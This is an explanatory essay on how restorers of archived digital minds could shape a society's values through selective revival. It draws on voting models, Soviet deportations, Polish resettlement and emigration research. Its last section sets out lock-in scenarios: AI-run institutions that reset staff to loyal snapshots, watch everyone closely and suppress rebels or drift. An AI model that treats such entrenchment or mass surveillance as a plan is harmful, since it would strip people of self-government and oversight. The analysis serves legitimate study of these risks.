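Suppose each mind now wants the society to extend to 8 points beyond twice her own position, and her loss is the square of the distance between that size and the actual one. The median member then always wants the society to be 8 points larger than it is. Minds return in batches of ten points. The founders again run from 0 to 20, so their median member, at 10, wants the society to extend to 28 and prefers 30 to 20. If everyone treats each vote as the last, the society grows to 30, then 40, and after eight votes the whole archive is running.

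Voters who look ahead have to work backwards from the end:

- At 90, the median member wants 98 and votes to go to 100.
- At 80, she wants 88. If she admits another batch, the next vote will take the society to 100, which is 12 points too far. If she refuses, it stays 8 points short, so she refuses.
- At 70, she wants 78 and can safely go to 80, knowing that the society will stop there.

The same reasoning makes 60, 40 and 20 stopping points, so the founders admit nobody. About 57% of them would welcome one more batch if it were the last, but they expect it to lead to another. This result holds as long as minds give the next period at least 43% as much weight as the present one.

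Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), whom Roberts credits with building on his results, apply this logic to constitutions and coalitions as well as clubs. An arrangement can last because the alternatives people prefer to it would be unstable. Here, the society stays at 20 because a society of 30 would soon become one of 40.

Roberts expects this pattern in clubs that share the cost of something everybody can use, because each new member lowers the bill for the rest. A restored society that pays for a data centre's cooling and repairs might be such a club. Its members would always want to admit a few more minds, and only the fear of further growth would stop them.

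Fear of whom a newcomer would admit can delay even a friend's revival. Shalev, Maschler and Barberà (1998), in *Voting for Voters*, modelled a society that holds a fixed number of elections, in which a single vote is enough to admit a candidate. Suppose a founder gains 1 for each period she spends with a friend and loses 1 for each period with an enemy, and there are two elections left. If she admits her friend now, she gains 2, but at the next election he admits three of his own friends, who are her enemies, and she loses 3, for a net loss of 1. If she leaves him in storage until the last election, she gains 1.

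### Promises and newcomers without votes

The farsighted founders would admit more people if they could bind their successors. Those 57% would support a law that permanently fixed the society's size at 30, and 100,000 more minds would return.

In *Time-consistent immigration policy under economic and cultural externalities*, Bisin and Zanella (2017) reach a similar conclusion about countries. In their model, natives and newcomers care about the country's cultural mix as well as wages and public services. Natives oppose immigration more strongly when they can't commit the government to a future policy, because earlier immigrants will have a say in it. They also postpone admissions, which gives newcomers less influence over later decisions. The equivalent for restoration would be to write the constitution before waking most of the archive.

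Natives in the model also look for ways to constrain later governments, such as building walls or limiting immigrants' political rights. Founders could block entry more completely than any country can by deleting part of the archive, or they could revive people without letting them vote. In the example that stopped at 36, denying newcomers the vote would keep policy at 10, the founders' median. Every newcomer would then make the founders richer, so they would revive all 800,000 remaining minds at once.

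Founders might be wrong to fear newcomers' votes. After the Soviet Union collapsed, immigrants equal to about 20% of Israel's population arrived with little wealth but many skills. In *Migration Induced Redistribution*, Razin and Sadka (2018) found that native-born Israelis of every income group gained whether or not the immigrants voted. The only group that didn't gain was low-skilled immigrants if immigrants voted, and skilled immigrants if they didn't. However, these results concern income, and founders who worried about values would have a different reason to refuse newcomers the vote.

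A promise to revive everyone has the opposite problem. The median founder gets 20 from full revival and 26.8 from admitting nobody, so she would break the promise if she could. Before the catastrophe, most people would have supported it. If being in storage counts as zero, the 78% of the archive above 22 on the scale do better in a society of everyone than in one that stops at 36. But all of the founders come from the other 22%, so they would have to be unable to break the promise, for example because a machine they can't reprogram releases minds on a timetable.

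### More than one question

Roberts's proof that the median member decides assumes that all members can be placed in a single order. Minds that disagree about computing power, religion and the status of copies can't be ordered this way, so there may be no option that beats every other in a majority vote.

Suppose three factions of equal size have to choose the next group to revive, and they rank the candidates like this:

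- The first faction prefers engineers, then teachers, then priests.
- The second prefers teachers, then priests, then engineers.
- The third prefers priests, then engineers, then teachers.

Two of the three factions prefer reviving engineers to teachers, two prefer teachers to priests, and two prefer priests to engineers. If the chair puts two groups to a vote and then matches the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can have any group revived by bringing it up last. The founders' values would still influence the outcome, but an unnoticed rule about voting order could matter as much.

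This makes the stopping points in the examples less credible. A real society might keep reopening the question of admission, because a majority would always have preferred a different group to the one just revived. That would be unstable, but it might bring back more of the archive as each faction gets its turn. The process could instead end in deadlock if the constitution requires factions to agree before anyone returns.

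The examples also assume that a society's members care only about its median. The median depends on how many newcomers fall on each side of it, and hardly at all on how far away they are. In the example that stops at 36, the founders could instead have admitted the 160,000 minds at the far end of the scale, from 84 to 100, and the median would still have been 18. Founders who had to live and work with the newcomers would probably not see the two groups as equivalent.

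### Deciders who are not revived minds

Surviving humans, a company or an AI system might control the machines instead of the founders. Newcomers would then have no vote on admissions, and the same decision-maker would choose every group. An owner who rented out the minds' labour and cared only about output would revive everyone the hardware could run. But a board member whose own political position was 30, and who valued the society's wealth as the founders do, would extend the society to 60, where the median matches her view, and stop.

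If the revived population votes on whether an outside board stays in office, that board too has a reason to wake people who will be grateful to it. *Immigrants as future voters* (Hillman and Long, 2021) considers political parties with a similar interest, and notes that Western democracies' immigration policies have often contradicted the predictions of international economics. A party might admit immigrants whose arrival hurts its present supporters if it expects the immigrants to vote for it later.

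The board could influence who is revived even after it gives up power. If it revived the minds from 0 to 50 and then handed power to them, they would admit nobody else, as in the table. If it instead revived a balanced 20% first and then left, its successors would vote to bring back everyone.

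## What moving and removing people has done to the values of populations

In the club models, founders refuse newcomers because of how they might vote. Governments have gone much further to get the population they wanted, and millions of emigrants have changed the make-up of whole regions without government planning. Researchers have studied several of these episodes and measured what later happened to the values of those who moved, those they joined or those they left behind.

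### The tools governments have used

A new railway may change who lives in a town, but it is demographic engineering only if the government built it at least partly for that reason. Most of the tools have a rough counterpart in a restoration:

| Tool | Historical example | Counterpart in a restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | The removal of Germans from the land Poland gained in 1945 | Leaving minds in storage |
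| Killing | Nazi Germany's murder of Europe's Jews | Deleting minds from the archive |
| Settlement | The movement of Polish families onto the land the Germans had left | Filling rebuilt hardware with chosen minds |
| Birth policy | Romania's ban on most abortions in 1966 | Deciding how many copies to run |
| Admission | Australia's 1901 immigration law, which kept out most non-Europeans | Deciding who returns next |

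An expelled family goes on living elsewhere, whereas a stored mind does nothing until someone revives it. The table has no row for choosing which snapshot of a mind to restore, because no government has been able to replace its citizens with their younger selves.

A government can also change an electorate without moving anyone. It can restrict who can vote, as Estonia, Latvia and New Caledonia have done, or bar people from office, as in denazification and lustration.

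Many of the largest cases came during or just after wars, when governments doubted the loyalty of a minority or took over new territory. These governments mostly wanted secure borders and populations they could rely on. Any change in attitudes to women's work or religion was largely a side effect, like the rise in support for policy B when restorers revived engineers to repair the data centres.

### Deportees and their neighbours

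Between 1939 and 1944 the Soviet government deported 2.16 million people from the west of the country to Siberia and Central Asia. It suspected that some members of their ethnic groups were collaborating with Nazi Germany or might do so. The deportees included more than a million Soviet Germans, over 450,000 Chechens, almost 185,000 Crimean Tatars and over 75,000 Meskhetian Turks.

The authorities took everyone in these groups, including children, but did not put them in camps. Deportees usually had to find lodgings with local families. They worked in the same places as the locals, though only in manual jobs, and their children typically went to the same schools. They could not leave and had to report regularly to the secret police.

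Miho, Jarotschkin and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *Diffusion of Gender Norms*, used the deportations to test whether values spread between groups that live side by side without being asked to cooperate. They studied attitudes to gender roles because the groups differed sharply on these. The traditionally Protestant Germans had the most egalitarian attitudes of any large group involved. The Chechens, Crimean Tatars and Meskhetian Turks, traditionally Sunni Muslims, had less egalitarian ones. Most locals in Siberia were Russians, whose norms fell between the two. In Central Asia the locals' norms were at least as restrictive as the Muslim deportees', and polygyny and child marriage were widespread.

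Within each region, the researchers compared localities that had received mostly Protestant deportees with those that had received mostly Muslims. Central authorities set a quota of each group for every region, but within a region officials sent people wherever manual workers were scarce, regardless of the deportees' ethnicity or skills. The mix of deportees in a locality was therefore unrelated to its earlier ethnic and religious make-up, its economy or its geography, which makes the comparison credible. The researchers did not use places without deportees as a comparison because those tended to be further from railways and prison camps.

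*Diffusion of Gender Norms* measures outcomes with a 2016 survey in Russia and four Central Asian countries, and includes only people from the local majority group to exclude descendants of deportees. Locals had more egalitarian attitudes where the deportees had been Protestants than where they had been Muslims. More women there ran businesses, while the rate among men was the same, which suggests that the explanation isn't simply a better business climate. Respondents' mothers were also better educated in the Protestant localities, but only if they had finished compulsory schooling after the deportees came. The 2024 journal version also includes labour force participation and fertility among the signs of greater equality.

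In Price equation terms, all of this change is transmission, because the study covers only families who already lived there and so excludes the effect of replacing one group with another. A restorer who calculated only the average position of the minds on a list would miss this kind of change, because the restored minds would also influence those already running.

Norms of gender equality spread more than norms of discrimination. One possible reason is that the Soviet government had been promoting equality between the sexes since 1917, so locals who copied the Germans were adopting norms that schools and officials already approved of. If that is right, revived minds will have more influence when their values agree with the new society's institutions, and the people who write its first laws will affect which values spread.

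The more deportees there were relative to locals, the more their norms affected local attitudes, except in the quarter of localities with the highest ratio. There, the locals' attitudes no longer depended on which group had come, although the number of women running businesses still did. The biggest groups may have had less contact with locals, because officials were more likely to lodge deportees with local families and send their children to local schools when the group was not too large.

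These results suggest that a group can become too large to influence its neighbours' attitudes, perhaps because it no longer needs to mix with them. The earlier model of conformity, in which everyone moves halfway towards the average around them, predicts instead that a larger group always has more influence.

The study's main weakness is that it uses religion as a stand-in for gender norms. The Germans were also more literate and better educated than the other deportees, so locals may have learned the value of schooling from them and changed their views of women as a result. The comparison also does not show what would have happened if nobody had come. The researchers found attitudes below the regional average where the share of Protestants was lowest and above it where the share was highest, so both groups may have had an effect. Intermarriage probably does not explain the results, because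 they also hold in Central Asia alone, where deportees and locals rarely married each other.

### Keeping a community together or scattering it

When Poland's borders moved west at the end of the Second World War, Germans had to leave the new western territories, and Poles had to leave the eastern borderlands, which now belonged to the Soviet Union. Many of these Poles went west, where voluntary migrants from elsewhere in Poland joined them (Charnysh 2022, *Uprooted*). The transfers made Poland as a whole more uniformly Polish, but the resettlement, which Charnysh describes as arbitrary, increased cultural variety within the areas that received migrants.

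Some of the people from the east came from Galicia, which Austria had ruled until 1918. A nearly random process placed some Galician families in western villages where most settlers came from Galicia, and others in villages where Galicians were a minority. Both groups were Galician and had lost their homes, so a difference between their descendants probably comes from the community rather than the family.

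Charnysh and Peisakhin (2021), in *The Role of Communities in the Transmission of Political Values*, surveyed descendants of families who had to leave Galicia. Those in Galician-majority settlements were more likely than those in other settlements to hold values associated with Austrian rule, and were more similar to people whose families had never had to move. These differences remained about a century after Austrian rule ended and some seventy years after the families left Galicia.

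Besides picking names, copies, snapshots and dates, restorers decide who will live and work together. Two restorers could revive the same people in the same order and still get different societies, as an illustration with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 revived minds belong to a community whose members all score 1 on the question of common computing power. Everyone else scores 0, and support for B still starts at 0.25. At the end of each year, everyone moves halfway towards the average of their district.

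- If the restorers spread the community evenly, it makes up a tenth of every district, and the average everywhere is 0.1. Its members move from 1 to 0.55, then 0.33, then 0.21. After three years nobody in the society supports B.
- If the restorers put the community in one district with 250 other minds, the average there is 0.8. The members never fall below that, and the other 250 reach 0.4 in the first year. B then has 1,250 supporters, or 12.5% of the society, for as long as the district keeps to itself.

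The average position in the whole society is 0.1 in both cases. The second result may overstate the community's influence, because the Soviet evidence suggests that neighbours may ignore the norms of a group that greatly outnumbers them. Even if the 250 stay at 0, B keeps 1,000 supporters instead of none.

Scattering can therefore weaken a minority even if every member is restored. A restorer might do it with good intentions, for example to prevent segregation. It would make a small minority less likely to quarrel with its neighbours, but also less likely to still exist in fifty years.

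The Polish evidence has limits. People have had decades to move, and those who disliked a strongly Galician village may have left, which would make the villages look better at passing on values than they were. The study also concerns values that communities had held for generations and practised together. Minds who share an opinion about computing power but have never met may not preserve it just because they live in the same district.

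### A deportation that its victims' grandchildren resent

Konopacki and Swierblewski (2025) used eyewitness accounts, memoirs and documents to study the Crimean Tatars themselves, whom the Soviet government deported in 1944. They conclude that the government wanted to remove the Tatars from Crimea permanently and cut their cultural and social ties with it. The government largely kept them out of Crimea for 47 years. Miho and colleagues date the end of the restriction on leaving exile to 1991.

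The attempt to cut the ties seems to have strengthened them. Hunger and disease killed many deportees indiscriminately, so Lupu and Peisakhin (2017), in *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations*, could study the effects of suffering without worrying that the worst-hit families had been more hostile to the state beforehand. In 2014 they surveyed several generations of the same community.

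In a summary for the website Good Authority, Lupu writes that identities formed by victimhood persisted in families across three generations. These identities affected how descendants reacted to political events, whether they voted and for whom. He attributes at least part of the strong anti-Russian feeling among young Crimean Tatars directly to what had happened to their relatives more than 70 years earlier.

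Russia annexed Crimea in the year of the survey, which may have made old grievances feel more urgent and the effects look larger than in a quieter year. But grievances that matter mainly in a crisis are still important, because people decide during crises whom to trust and whether to fight.

The deportation immediately changed the values of Crimea's population by changing who lived there. It also gave the exiles, who are missed if only Crimea's residents are counted, a stronger reason to oppose the government than they had before. In Price's equation, the first change is selection and the second is transmission, and the two can go in opposite directions. A government that counts only the first will overestimate what it has gained.

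The deported Tatars' grandchildren had no memory of the deportation and learned about it at home. This matters for restoration because a mind stored for fifty years would not remember those years either. After waking, it could learn that others had been voting and multiplying in the meantime, and who had decided to leave it in storage. Lupu and Peisakhin's results make it plausible that such a mind would be resentful. They don't show how resentful, since the Tatars' families had starved and the mind would have felt nothing while in storage.

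### People who chose to leave

In the deportations, a government moved entire ethnic groups, so there was hardly any selection within a group. Voluntary migrants, by contrast, select themselves. Research on voluntary migration provides little evidence about what a government can achieve on purpose, because nobody plans its effect on values. It provides more evidence about what happens when the people who leave or arrive differ from everyone else, as restored people would if restorers chose them from an archive.

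Between 1850 and 1920, a large share of Scandinavia's population emigrated, mostly to North America. Emigrating means leaving relatives and neighbours, so it should be easier for people who depend on them less. Knudsen (2019), in *Those Who Stayed*, tested this idea with population censuses and passenger lists. Nobody had surveyed these people, so she inferred their values from how their parents had lived. Children were more likely to emigrate later if their parents had given them unusual names, if they had grown up in a household of just parents and children, or if the family had weak ties to the parents' birthplaces.

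The difference between emigrants and people who stayed shrank when circumstances made leaving socially easier, which makes sense because someone whose friends are already in America does not need to be especially independent to join them. A restoration that relied on volunteers could produce a similar pattern. People willing to wake first, alone in a ruined world, might be unusually independent, and they might write the constitution before later, more ordinary groups are restored.

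In Knudsen's theory, emigration made the districts that people left more collectivist, meaning that residents were more inclined to put their group before themselves. Some of the change was immediate, because the most individualistic people had gone. The rest came through upbringing, since the emigrants' children grew up elsewhere and the children who remained had more collectivist parents and neighbours.

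*Those Who Stayed* (2021) uses data on 1.5 million emigrants and 10 million stayers in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, so about 13% left. If the emigrants had been on average half a standard deviation more individualistic than the population they came from (an invented figure), the average of the remaining population would have fallen by 0.13 × 0.5 / 0.87, or about 0.075 standard deviations. In a district that lost a third of its people, the average would have fallen by 0.25 standard deviations. These changes are small for such a large migration, although upbringing could have enlarged them over time.

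A child's name is only a rough guide to individualism. It might also reflect a family's education, wealth or contact with towns, which could affect emigration regardless of individualism. Districts that lost many people probably also differed in poverty and soil, so a simple comparison would not separate the effects of emigration from its causes.

Karadja and Prawitz (2016), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, found a way around the second problem when they studied how emigration affected politics in Swedish communities. Severe frosts had started the first wave of emigration, and later emigrants tended to follow earlier ones. Frost was bad everywhere, but it led to more emigration from places with cheaper travel within Sweden. By combining data on frost and travel costs, they could isolate differences in emigration that were unlikely to have come from local politics.

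Emigration can change politics without changing anybody's values. If workers can afford a ticket to America, they can credibly threaten to leave, and an employer may have to treat them better. Minds in a restored society with only one data centre would have nowhere to go, so they couldn't put this pressure on the powerful.

### People who arrived and built a coalition

During the twentieth century, millions of white Southerners, who were on the whole racially and religiously conservative, moved to other parts of the United States. In *The Other Great Migration*, Bazzi, Ferrara and colleagues (2023) study politics in the places where these Southerners settled and conclude that the migrants hastened the realignment of the parties and strengthened the New Right, a movement that joined racial and religious conservatism to economic conservatism.

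The newcomers made that coalition possible rather than just adding votes to one side. In an essay for the Broadstreet blog, Bazzi and colleagues trace the coalition to the 1960s. Economic conservatives already lived in these places, and the migrants gave them partners for a broader alliance.

In the running example, a new partner could give B a narrow majority. A society of 10,000 drawn fairly from the archive has 4,013 supporters of B. Suppose it admits 2,000 minds who have no opinion about common computing power but care deeply about having religious schools. B's supporters offer to fund the schools, and all 2,000 newcomers agree to vote for B in return. B now has 6,013 of 12,000 votes, although nobody has changed their mind about computing power. A test of the newcomers' views on computing power would have raised no concern.

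The migrants also influenced the people around them. They built evangelical churches, spread right-wing media, married non-Southerners and lived alongside them. Bazzi and colleagues tracked non-Southern households and found that exposure to Southern white neighbours made these households more likely to adopt conservative religious norms.

In both the American migration and the Soviet deportations, a minority changed some of its neighbours' norms, although the Southerners chose to move and the deportees did not. The Southerners could also found their own churches and newspapers, which probably gave them more influence than their numbers alone would have. To predict a group's influence, a restorer would need to know whether it will have its own organisations as well as how many members it has.

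These migrants chose where to go, so they may have favoured places that were already becoming more conservative or religious. Following the same households over time helps address this problem by showing whether people changed after their neighbours did. But it cannot completely rule out that families who disliked the migrants moved away, leaving behind those most open to the migrants' ideas.

### What carries over to digital minds

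The effect of selection carries over most securely to digital populations, because adding or removing people with particular values changes the overall mix in the same way whether they are moved physically or as files. Influence on neighbours probably carries over too, at least for emulated humans, who would begin with human habits of imitation. It is less clear whether this holds for AI systems of other designs, because groups of language models tested in naming games differed widely in how easily a minority could sway them.

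Selective restoration could change a population's average values much more than historical migrations did, because migrations usually left most people where they were, whereas a restoration starts with nobody running. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a population and its average is half a standard deviation above the population's. If the group emigrates, the average of those who stay falls by about 0.005 standard deviations. If the group is the only part of the archive to be revived, the average rises by 0.5 standard deviations, about a hundred times as much. A restorer could make this change with a single list of minds to revive, whereas researchers studying human populations have to look for small changes across thousands of villages.

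None of these governments or migrants had exact copies of people. Some of the Germans whom the Soviet authorities sent to a town were surely less egalitarian than the local Russians, but a restorer could fill the town with copies of one German whose opinions had already been checked. No policy has ever returned a murdered population to its home, but a restorer could also bring that German back after she had died.

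That last difference is partly encouraging, because restorers who regret leaving a minority in storage can still revive it unless somebody has deleted the files. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that past generations might have some claim on future resources, because one could arguably benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes or building replicas of them. The claim would be much easier to meet for people in an archive, since no one would have to guess what they were like.

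Crimean Tatars who survived the Soviet deportation to Central Asia told their children about it, and those children told their own. Whoever controls the restoration of digital minds could prevent this by leaving entire families in storage, or by restoring survivors from snapshots taken before the conflict, so that they would not remember it. Resentment like the Crimean Tatars' might then never arise, and a government would have one less reason to hesitate before removing a population.

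Selective restoration could also leave fewer records than deportation. Moving two million people takes trains, guards and lists. The secret police counted the deportees in 1946 and again in 1951, which let researchers work out decades later who had gone where. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could invisibly create, imprison or murder digital minds inside a computer. The only evidence that anyone had chosen among the backups might be a list of revived minds, and whoever made the choice would hold it.

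Killing or expelling a human population also destroys the economy that made the territory worth having, which gives conquerors a reason to hold back. Bostrom and Shulman point out that this reason may not apply to digital minds. An attacker who hacks or replaces them can leave the hardware intact and take over its output, and so has a stronger reason to strike.

A conqueror could have a much stronger incentive to replace a digital population than a human one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a territory produces 100 units a day. If the conqueror expels a human population and settlers refill the territory evenly over five years, it loses about half of five years' output, or 100 × 365 × 2.5 = 91,250 units. If it takes three days to delete a digital population and load its own workers, it loses 300 units. It could also copy the most skilled victims before deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman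 note that much of a digital state's wealth might consist of the knowledge its minds contain, which a thief could take in one attack.

The same economics apply to those who restore minds after an accidental fire, even though there is no conqueror. The surviving machines will run any mind equally well, so reviving one faction instead of another hardly reduces production. Soviet officials who needed labourers had to accept people whose loyalty they doubted, but restorers can run more copies of the people they trust.

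Such upheavals could also come more often. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a normal human lifetime would contain an implausibly large number of them. If a society runs at 100 times human speed and has one violent change of power every 50 subjective years, there will be one every six calendar months. A human who lived alongside it for 80 years would see 160, and after each one somebody could decide again which minds to run.

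The Soviet evidence suggests that later revivals might not fully reverse the effects of an earlier choice about whom to revive. Most of the deportees and their descendants left as soon as the authorities let them, the Chechens from 1956 and most of the others from 1991. Yet in 2016 the attitudes of people who had lived beside them still differed depending on which group officials had sent.

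## How long a changed mix of values would last

Seventy years after the Soviet deportations, researchers could still measure their effect on neighbours' attitudes. But that effect was a small difference between villages, which is much less than a lasting majority for policy B. After a restoration, argument and new experience would normally start to reduce any shift the restorers had caused.

If 5% of the remaining gap between the new society's average and the archive's closes in each period (an invented figure), 0.95ⁿ of the shift is left after *n* periods. That is 51% after 13 periods and 10% after 45. The engineers revived for their skill started with an average position of 0.53, so B would lose its majority among them after about 15 periods, when the average drops below 0.25. In the society revived by opinion, which started at 2.67, that would take about 46 periods.

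Contact among the running minds would not close the gap by itself. In the earlier model of conformity, everyone moved towards the average around them, but the average did not change. The minds whose arguments could have pulled it back are in storage, so the pull has to come from outside the group, for example from the conditions that led most of the archive to oppose B. If the catastrophe changed those conditions, the society may move towards a new average instead. People who have had to share a few surviving machines might even drift further towards B for as long as the shortage lasts.

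### Pulls and anchors

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, combine several of these pulls in one model. In each step, a simulated person's values move partway towards their neighbours' average, the values that best fit current conditions, and an AI assistant's record of what the person used to value. The default weight on current conditions is 0.05, the same as the 5% above, but the researchers assumed that number rather than measured it.

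The assistant acts as an anchor on its user's values because its record lags behind them. In the researchers' simulations, a population took longer to recover from a sudden change in conditions when the assistants had more influence. By default, though, the record closes a tenth of the gap with the user in each step, so in a simple version of the model the old values eventually fade.

A snapshot never updates, which makes it a stronger anchor. Tomašev and colleagues compare their assistants to the "stubborn" people in a 1990 model by Friedkin and Johnsen, who stay partly attached to their first opinions however long they talk to others. In that model the population usually settles into permanent disagreement. A mind repeatedly restored to a saved state would be stubborn in much the same way.

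The table applies the default weights to a single shift caused by a restoration. In the rows with assistants, the assistants start with the shifted values.

| What happens after the shift (illustration) | How much of it is left |
|---|---|
| 5% of the gap closes each period | Half after about 13 periods |
| The same, with assistants of default influence | Half after about 25 periods |
| The same, with assistants five times as influential | Half after about 80 periods |
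| No assistants, but a fifth of the minds constantly return to their snapshots | A third, permanently |
| No assistants, but everyone returns to a snapshot every ten periods | 80% on average, permanently |

In the fourth row, the other four-fifths of the minds move 5% of the way towards the archive's average and 5% of the way towards their own society's average each period. They settle at a sixth of the original shift, so the whole society keeps 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/6, or about a third, of that shift. A police force and civil service staffed by copies of one trusted snapshot, as Shulman imagined, could therefore keep a much larger population's values from returning fully to the archive's average without making arrests.

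### Why past rulers could not stop change

Many rulers would have liked to keep their societies as they were. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky gives several reasons they failed. Rulers died, and something changed each time power passed to a successor. New generations replaced old ones. Governments could not watch everybody, natural events upset their plans, and some governments wanted to improve things. Foreign rivals could also attack. Karnofsky thinks technology could greatly weaken all of these causes except foreign attack.

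Researchers disagree about how much ageing matters. *AGI and Lock-in*, discussed below, cites Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons.

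How the population ages may matter more than how its leader does. The panel surveys described earlier suggest that societies change largely because young people replace older ones. Adults in those surveys moved by about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If every engineer in the restored society moved that far back towards the archive's average each decade, B's majority would take about 40 years to disappear (0.28 / 0.07 = 4 decades). In the society revived by opinion, it would take nearly 350 years. In practice some engineers would move the other way, which would make both times longer. These are subjective years, so minds running at 100 times human speed would live through the 350 in three and a half calendar years.

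A digital society would still need new minds as its hardware grew, and whoever designs them could prevent the change in values that a new generation usually brings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists shaping future generations' preferences as one way to lock in values, along with permanently loyal AI supporters and commitments that nobody can revoke. Restorers who made new minds to agree with them would not need to censor anyone. If they filled 90,000 new places with minds at the original average of 2.67, and the first 10,000 drifted back to 0, the society's average would still be 2.40.

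### The argument that values could last for millions of years

The most detailed case for lock-in is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper, from a research organisation, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, but does not claim that anyone will build them.

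Under one definition, a feature of the future is locked in at some moment if people could not have known beforehand how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This definition suits a restoration because it covers founders who could change their minds about the archive but almost certainly won't.

The argument begins with the limits of writing, which preserves only a little of what a writer thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined, but a saved mind could answer such questions. An institution could therefore store its values as one or more minds, either emulated people or AI systems that had spent a long time learning what its founders meant.

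Errors in the files would not build up, because computers can compare copies and correct any that differs from the majority. If each of three copies of an entry has an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, the chance that at least two are damaged is about 3 × 0.01², or 3 in 10,000. With five copies, the chance that a majority are damaged is about 1 in 100,000. Keeping copies on different continents would protect the files against fires and earthquakes, which can damage everything in one building at once.

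However, preserving the files perfectly doesn't guarantee that the staff run from them will stay loyal. A system has to learn as it works, and learning could change its values if they are mixed up with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues accept that individual systems might drift. They propose that when a hard decision comes up, the institution should wake fresh copies of the original mind, tell them only what they need to know, and ask them to judge. It could brief the copies in different ways and let them discuss the result. For routine work, it could frequently return its staff to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise those that had been working longer.

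This procedure removes random drift much better than drift with a common cause. If nine copies each have an independent 10% chance of reaching a judgment the founders would have rejected, a majority will do so only about 0.09% of the time. But copies of one mind are likely to find the same argument convincing, and a vote would then confirm the mistake. The three authors answer that an institution that feared such arguments could stop investigating them, and could even halt philosophy and technological progress.

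An institution of this kind would have no succession problem, since its staff would not age and it could replace any it lost with copies. The remaining threats would come from outsiders. The argument that it could contain them rests on the demanding assumption that it has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. It could then run more loyal systems than there were potential rebels, and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

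Finnveden and colleagues think the claims about storage and dominance are solid. They are less sure about drift, saying that an institution could "more likely than not" practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that readers should give this at least a 20% probability.

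This assumes that someone can build AI systems that reliably share an institution's goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. Emulated people would avoid that problem, but their values drift, and copies of one person can become rivals, like those of the would-be president. The three authors therefore expect specially designed AI to suit lock-in better. An archive made up mostly of human minds would be a poor starting point for lock-in unless the restorers edited those minds or ruled them through AI.

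Surveillance would also cost more after a catastrophe than in the rich future the authors have in mind. They calculated from 2022 prices that chips at least roughly as powerful as a human brain could be rented for about $10 an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a brain emulation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the computing power of those chips. In a society with 10,000 places, half would go to guards if each resident had one emulated guard. Restorers could manage with far fewer guards, but watching everybody closely would still be most expensive in the first few years.

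### Communities that reset themselves

Resets could keep a society stable without guards. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Karnofsky imagines a government that controls the virtual environment its citizens live in and programs it to resist change. If a new ruler is about to take over, or a different religion is about to become dominant, the environment prevents the change or returns everyone to an earlier state. Someone outside could still hack or destroy the server, but the server might be light years from anyone who cared to.

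Karnofsky finds the idea disturbing but says the same mechanism could permanently stop dictators from taking power or protect basic human rights. The restorers could also use it to keep a majority for policy B. If they set the software to reset everyone whenever support for B fell below 50%, the engineers' society would get through its first 15 periods and then live through them again, with nobody inside remembering the debates in which B had lost its majority.

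Robin Hanson replied the same day in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), on his blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that digital people would do nearly all the work, including building and cooling the computers they ran on. As equipment and organisations changed, minds restored from an old snapshot would know only the old ways of working. Replacing the whole workforce with them would be "crazy expensive", he argued, and societies that didn't do it would outcompete those that did. Spies and censorship would add to the cost.

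As a hypothetical example, suppose workers' skills improve by 2% a year in rival societies while one society keeps restoring its workers from the same snapshot. The rivals' workers would be 1.8 times as productive after 30 years (1.02³⁰) and 7.2 times as productive after 100.

In the comments on the post, Karnofsky suggested that a society could lock in things that hardly affect production. Modern states have differed enormously in ideology and respect for human rights while remaining economically and militarily competitive with each other. Hanson argued that lock-in would need a civilisation-wide government or a large advantage for defenders, so resetting virtual environments seemed irrelevant to whether it would happen. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that if such conditions held, he would worry much more about lock-in with digital resets than with today's technology. A society could also lose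 less from resets by keeping people's research results while resetting their minds.

Hanson is right that a reset doesn't protect anyone from a stronger neighbour, but a restoration fits the exceptions he allows quite well. If one group holds all the surviving machines, it already governs the whole digital civilisation, and no rival can exploit its falling productivity. Resets would then deal with the other threat to its rule, the changing opinions of its own population. Its position would be weaker if biological humans or another data centre had survived, because they could attack it, trade with its members or offer them somewhere else to go.

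### MacAskill's estimate and Hanson's doubts

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument. He prefers the title's term to "lock-in" because there is no sharp line between events that fix the future and events that only make some futures much more likely. He looks for events that could easily have gone another way and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how good the future is.

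Besides institutions run by AGI, he discusses several other mechanisms:

- Immortal rulers could stay in power. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army.
- Designed citizens could sincerely support the regime they lived under, which would then have no need to spy on them.
- People could edit their own minds, for example to make their faith in a religion or party unshakeable.
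- Technological change would slow as less remained to be discovered, and a single world power would face no competitors.
- If defence became much easier than attack, whoever first settled a star system could keep it indefinitely.

He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal view, not calculated from data. Variance measures how widely possible futures differ in value. A fall of a third would reduce their standard deviation by about 18% (1 − √(2/3)), so most of the uncertainty would remain.

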